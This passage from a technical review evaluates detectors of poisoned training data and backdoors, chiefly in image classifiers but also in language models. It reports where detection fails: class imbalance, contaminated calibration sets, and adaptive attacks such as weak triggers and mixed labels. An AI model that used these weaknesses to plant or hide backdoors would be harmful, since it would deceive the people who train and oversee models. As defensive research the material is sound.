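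With a small calibration set, however, the procedure may flag nothing. The lowest possible p-value with 100 calibration examples is 1/101. If the target is for 10% of flags to be wrong and 50,000 examples are tested, the procedure has to flag at least 4,951 examples or none. With 500 poisoned examples, it would almost certainly flag none. About 1,000 calibration examples might be enough, but only if nearly all the poisoned examples scored below the lowest-scoring calibration example. The proof also assumes that the scoring model hasn't trained on the examples being tested, which isn't true of RPP.

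Chen, Li and colleagues reverse the conformal rule to find poisoned image-caption pairs. They calibrate on pairs that already look poisoned, so the rule limits the share of poison that the detector misses instead of the share of clean pairs that it flags. This guarantee requires the calibration pairs to be typical of the rest of the poison, which is doubtful because the method selects the most extreme pairs. In their experiments, catching every poisoned pair meant flagging 5.79% of the clean ones on average. At that rate, if 0.5% of the data were poisoned, about 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

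### The cost of extra copies

If RPP's 0.016 seconds per CIFAR-10 image covers the original and three noisy copies, each evaluation takes about 0.004 seconds. For a dataset of 50,000 images, each extra copy per image would then add about 3.4 minutes, and using 100 copies per image would take 5.7 hours in total.

Processing many copies at once could make this much faster. At Cohen and colleagues' speed of 0.00015 seconds per copy, processing 100 copies of each of the 50,000 images would take less than 13 minutes.

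With larger images, training the preliminary model can take far longer than scoring. Lin and colleagues took 2.4 hours to train theirs on ImageNet10, which has about 13,000 training photos. Scoring all the photos would take about 8 minutes at 0.036 seconds per image.

### Removing, relabeling or inspecting the flagged examples

Removal is the easiest option, but in the example with 3,420 flags it deletes 2,970 clean images and leaves 50 poisoned ones, about 0.1% of the remaining data. That may still be too many. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks can succeed nearly 98% of the time with as little as 0.1% of the data poisoned. A rule that flags stable examples mostly deletes easy clean images, which the model can probably spare, but one that flags variable examples deletes hard and unusual ones,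 which may reduce accuracy more.

Relabeling keeps the images and can correct flipped labels. It can also break the link between a trigger and the attacker's class, but it doesn't help against clean-label poison, whose labels are already correct. If relabeling gives the wrong class to 10% of the clean images in the example, it adds 297 wrong labels while correcting at most 450.

Inspection by hand avoids most of these mistakes but takes time. At ten seconds per image, checking 3,420 flags would take 9.5 hours. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe DUTI, which uses trusted examples to find suspicious labels and passes them to an expert. An expert could recognize a wrong label or a visible patch, but might not notice a faint trigger or a clean-label poison.

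Checking where the flagged examples came from may be more efficient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that identifying poisoned data can help trace its source when many people contribute to a dataset. If one contributor supplied all 500 poisoned images and 100 clean ones, the detector would flag about 456 of these 600 images, or 76%, compared with about 6% of the images from honest contributors. The defender could then find the attacker without deciding whether any particular image was poisoned.

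## Stress tests: when the signal weakens or fails

Most of the detection rates above come from favorable conditions: classes of similar size, a preliminary model that has learned the trigger, a clean calibration set and an attacker who ignores the detector. Detection often gets much worse without these conditions, and severe class imbalance reduces it the most in the published tests.

### Imbalanced classes

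Lin and colleagues kept one class at full size and cut the others to a fraction of that size. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. In most of these tests, the attacker puts the trigger on images from the small classes and labels them as the large class. The table shows how SCALE-UP, which flags images whose predicted class stays the same under amplification, performed against BadNets on MNIST.

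| Imbalance ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | Largest class's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.9% | 17.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 56.8% | 53% |
| 100 | 100% | 84.3% | 92% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 96% |

Up to a ratio of 100, the false positive rate in the last column stays close to the largest class's share, so SCALE-UP may have been flagging nearly every clean image in that class. A model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class when an image is hard to read, which makes clean images of that class look stable. At a ratio of 200, SCALE-UP flagged almost nothing, and Lin and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

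RPP declines more slowly. These are averages over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Imbalance ratio | RPP, true positives | RPP, false positives | TED, true positives | SCALE-UP, true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 91.2% | 10.8% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 10.8% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 71.3% | 13.2% | 59.9% | 53.4% |
| 200 | 59.2% | 13.0% | 36.9% | 24.7% |

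The averages hide large differences between attacks. When the ratio increased from 2 to 100, RPP's detection of ISSBA fell from 89.0% to 52.2%, but its detection of BadNets rose from 96.7% to 100%.

These tests also change the amount of data. If the largest CIFAR-10 class keeps its 5,000 images, the whole dataset has 27,500 images at a ratio of 2 but only 5,450 at a ratio of 100, with 50 in each small class. Some of the decline may therefore occur because the preliminary model was trained on too few images of most classes.

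Imbalance also helps the attacker. With 0.3% of MNIST poisoned and a trigger of length 4, the attack succeeded 39.2% of the time on balanced data and 99.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200.

Logit adjustment, a training method that corrects the model's bias toward common classes, did not help the detector when Lin and colleagues tried it. RPP still found 83.0–99.2% of the BadNets images, but its false positive rate was 20–26% at ratios from 2 to 100, versus 3–9% in the main comparison.

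On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photos, RPP detected between 74.8% and 87.1% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack. Its false positive rates were 10.9–24.3%.

### Too little or too much noise

Lin and colleagues varied σ in tests with BadNets and found a different workable range for each dataset:

| Dataset | Workable σ |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.2–1.2 |
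| CIFAR-10 | 0.1–3.0 |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet10 | 0.1–2.0 |

Results varied by less than 20% within the ranges tested. On MNIST, the values ran from 0.05 to 0.5. Detection stayed close to 100% for most imbalance ratios and dropped slightly at the top of the range, where the imbalance was severe.

When the noise level is below the workable range, every RPP score approaches zero, so clean and triggered images become hard to tell apart. Above that range, the noise obscures the trigger along with the rest of the image. Severe class imbalance can hide this second problem. At σ = 1.5, the model still assigned 93.1% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's class when the imbalance ratio was 200, compared with 68.3% on balanced data. The attacker's class was also the largest, so the model may have assigned some of those images to it because of its size rather than the trigger.

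The largest noise scales in the CIFAR-10 range are too large for measuring distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within 0.25 of almost every image they tested on a normally trained network. If pixel values have the same scale in both studies, a flat boundary at 0.25 gives a flip rate of 40% at σ = 1, and one at 0.1 gives 46%. At σ = 0.1 the rates are 0.6% and 15.9%, which are much easier to tell apart. A noise scale that worked for finding stable examples may therefore not suit a search for examples near the boundary.

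### A weak or unsuitable preliminary model

RPP misses more poison when the preliminary model has had only a short training run, and this also happens with imbalanced data. Lin and colleagues' tests used BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| Imbalance ratio | Attack success, 20 passes | RPP detection, 20 passes | Attack success, 100 passes | RPP detection, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 88.1% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
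| 100 | 83.0% | 81.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 200 | 84.6% | 72.2% | 100% | 84.3% |

Even the early models had largely learned the backdoor. In a separate test on balanced MNIST, the detection rate was 73.1% for a trigger that worked 52.3% of the time and 97.2% for one that worked 90.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues did not score the data when the attack succeeded less than half the time because they consider a defense unnecessary in those cases, although a backdoor that works 49% of the time could still be useful to an attacker.

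If the preliminary model doesn't learn the backdoor, that is harmless only if the final model doesn't learn it either. This may not hold, because Granziol's experiment with a strong gradient penalty showed that a backdoor can start working late in training.

The model also has to be accurate on its ordinary task. In the Tiny ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues, a clean model classified 61.5% of images correctly. For two attacks, TrojanNN and ISSBA, the poisoned model's accuracy was only 47.0% and 45.5%, and the dropout-based detector PSBD had false positive rates of 22.2% and 20.9%. For the other five attacks, accuracy was at least 59% and the false positive rate was at most 10.8%. The difference is large, but two weak models are limited evidence.

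RPP's false positive rate against BadNets also depends on the network. It was 5.9% with Lin and colleagues' usual network for balanced CIFAR-10, and 10.1%, 13.7% and 18.3% with three other common networks.

Training the preliminary model on noisy images would probably weaken the signal. The model would learn to keep its predictions under noise, making them more stable on clean images, and RPP treats stability as suspicious. A calibrated threshold would move down with the clean scores, but the gap between clean and triggered images would be narrower. Lin and colleagues trained their image models on cropped and flipped images without added noise, so their results do not cover this case. A defender who has only a noise-trained model could try a larger σ than the one used in training.

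### A contaminated calibration set

Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot touch the calibration set, and they leave contamination for future work. The conformal rule allows a rough estimate of the damage. With 100 calibration images and a 5% target, RPP's cut-off is the sixth-lowest score. Suppose some of the 100 images carry the trigger, and triggered images always score lower than clean ones:

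| Triggered images among the 100 | Where the cut-off falls | Share of poison detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sixth-lowest clean score | 100% |
| 5 | Lowest clean score | 100% |
| 10 | Sixth-lowest of ten triggered scores | 55% |
| 20 | Sixth-lowest of twenty triggered scores | 29% |

Real scores overlap, so even five triggered images would do some harm by lowering the cut-off. In the earlier example with two normal curves, reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 1% lowers the detection rate from 64% to 37%. Six clean images with scores near zero would also do harm by pulling the cut-off down to almost zero, and a person checking them would find nothing wrong.

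A different kind of detector has tolerated contamination better. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many small random changes to a trained model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. Losses on clean inputs tend to rise and fall with those on trusted examples, while losses on triggered inputs follow a different pattern. The detector flags inputs whose losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted set.

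The contamination test used a CIFAR-10 model with a Blend backdoor. The table gives the chance that a triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. One version of the detector averages the correlations over all trusted images, and the other averages them within each class and takes the highest class average.

| Trusted set | Average over all images | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
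| Clean | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| 1% with the same trigger | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 5% with the same trigger | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| 5% with a different trigger | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Noise with σ = 0.05 on every image | 98.5% | 71.7% |

This gives only limited reassurance about RPP. An average over thousands of trusted images changes little when a few are bad, whereas RPP's cut-off is one low score among 100. The percentages also measure how well the detector ranks images, so they don't reflect any damage to a threshold chosen from the same trusted set.

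### Attackers who know the detector

Lin and colleagues tested RPP against two attackers who know how it works. One uses a weaker trigger and poisons 10% of the data to compensate. The other mixes relabeled poison with triggered images that keep their correct labels, so that the model responds to the trigger less consistently. The table compares both attacks with an ordinary BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, giving true and false positive rates in percent.

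| Imbalance ratio | Ordinary attack | Weak trigger | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5 / 5.9 | 99.7 / 15.9 | 90.0 / 6.8 |
| 2 | 96.7 / 3.2 | 92.0 / 12.4 | 81.5 / 13.1 |
| 100 | 100 / 9.2 | 71.0 / 22.8 | 61.8 / 16.9 |
| 200 | 83.3 / 14.3 | 46.5 / 23.0 | 59.7 / 26.4 |

On balanced data, neither attacker gains much, although the weak trigger nearly triples the false positive rate. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the weak trigger reduces detection from 83.3% to 46.5%. If 10% of the data were poisoned, fewer than one in five flags would then be correct, compared with one in ten under random flagging. However, the weak trigger requires the attacker to poison far more of the data than the 0.3% that is enough for a stronger trigger.

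Li and colleagues tested PSBD against an attacker who also interferes with training by adding a penalty that makes the model's outputs more stable under dropout. PSBD still found 96.7–100% of the poisoned images, with false positive rates of 11.4–15.7%. Its selection procedure raised the dropout rate from 0.7 to 0.8, which compensated for the change in the model. But the penalty applied to clean and poisoned images alike, and an attacker who treated them differently might do better.

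Tests like these can show that a detector is weak, but they can't establish a minimum detection rate. If one attacker reduces detection to 46.5%, the worst case in that setting is 46.5% or lower. If an attack fails, others may still succeed, and the researchers who designed the detector have tried only a few. Establishing a minimum would require a proof that covers every attack of a certain kind. Lin and colleagues say that they are testing representative strategies and do not claim that RPP withstands every strategy.

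Most backdoor defenses have had even less testing of this kind. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defenses and found that researchers almost never test against attackers who know the defense. More than 73% of the defenses had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder dataset. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that good results on the easy datasets often did not carry over to harder ones.

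### Language models and deployed systems

The noise test appears to have no published evaluations on language-model training data. Text is made of separate words or word fragments, so a defender can't add a small random number to each one as with pixels. The closest studies use other signals or look for something other than poisoned training examples.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) filter training examples by calculating how training on each one would change the output layer of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measure how evenly the change spreads over different directions and flag examples with an unusually even spread. They explain that a poisoned example has to teach the model the trigger while preserving its normal behavior, which pulls the weights in more directions.

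In tests on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned, GradSentry found every poisoned example. The attacks succeeded 50–99.5% of the time without a defense and never after filtering. On one dataset, WebQA, the reported scores imply that 54–58% of the flagged examples were poisoned and that the false positive rate was about 8–10%. These are good results, but GradSentry uses a gradient-based score, so they don't show whether output variability would work.

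Lyons Keenan and colleagues come closer to the noise test because they measure how a language model's loss varies under random changes, though they change the weights instead of the input. They trained Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a hostile reply when a trigger was present. Their detector ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, even when the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. It was nearly as accurate early in training, when Llama's backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts, but this test left out the prompts on which the backdoor failed. The detector is designed to check prompts sent to a finished model. It takes 12 seconds per prompt on the smaller model, so scoring 50,000 training examples would take about a week.

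Random changes to a prompt can give an unreliable signal. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, which is a different problem from poisoning. One baseline adds a random prefix to the question and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, it scored 0.77 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.45 on DeepSeek-Math-7B. According to the paper, the prefix has little effect on some models and makes others unstable.

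Outputs may also reveal little when poison is rare. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports that harmful behavior from poisoned fine-tuning data did not appear in generated text until more than 7.5% of the data was contaminated. Comparing the model's internal activations revealed contamination at 1%, but this method checks a whole model and does not identify which examples are poisoned.

RPP may raise too many false alarms because models are more stable on data they have trained on. Language models are also more confident on their training data, so *ConfGuard* (2025) checked for a similar problem in a backdoor detector for these models. It reports a consistently low false positive rate on 2,000 randomly chosen training examples, which is encouraging.

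There also appear to be no published reports on how well the noise test works in deployed systems.

### Effects by condition

| Condition | Evidence | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Severe class imbalance | Lin and colleagues, ten attacks on CIFAR-10 | RPP's average detection falls from 94.9% to 59.2% |
| Noise too weak or too strong | Lin and colleagues, BadNets on several datasets | Scores shrink toward zero, or the noise hides the trigger |
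| Backdoor only partly learned | Lin and colleagues, shorter training and weaker triggers | Detection falls to 72–88%; no tests below 50% attack success |
| Preliminary model inaccurate on clean images | Li and colleagues, two attacks on Tiny ImageNet | PSBD's false positive rate roughly doubles or more |
| Preliminary model trained with noise | No direct test | Clean images probably look more like triggered ones |
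| Contaminated calibration set | Calculation for RPP; Lyons Keenan and colleagues for another detector | RPP could miss about half the poison at 10% contamination; the other detector loses 5–12 points at 5% |
| Attacker who knows the detector | Lin and colleagues and Li and colleagues | RPP's detection falls as low as 46.5%; PSBD's stays above 96%; neither figure is a guaranteed minimum |
| Language-model training data | Zhao and colleagues, using gradients | Unknown for the noise test |
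| Deployed systems | None | Unknown |
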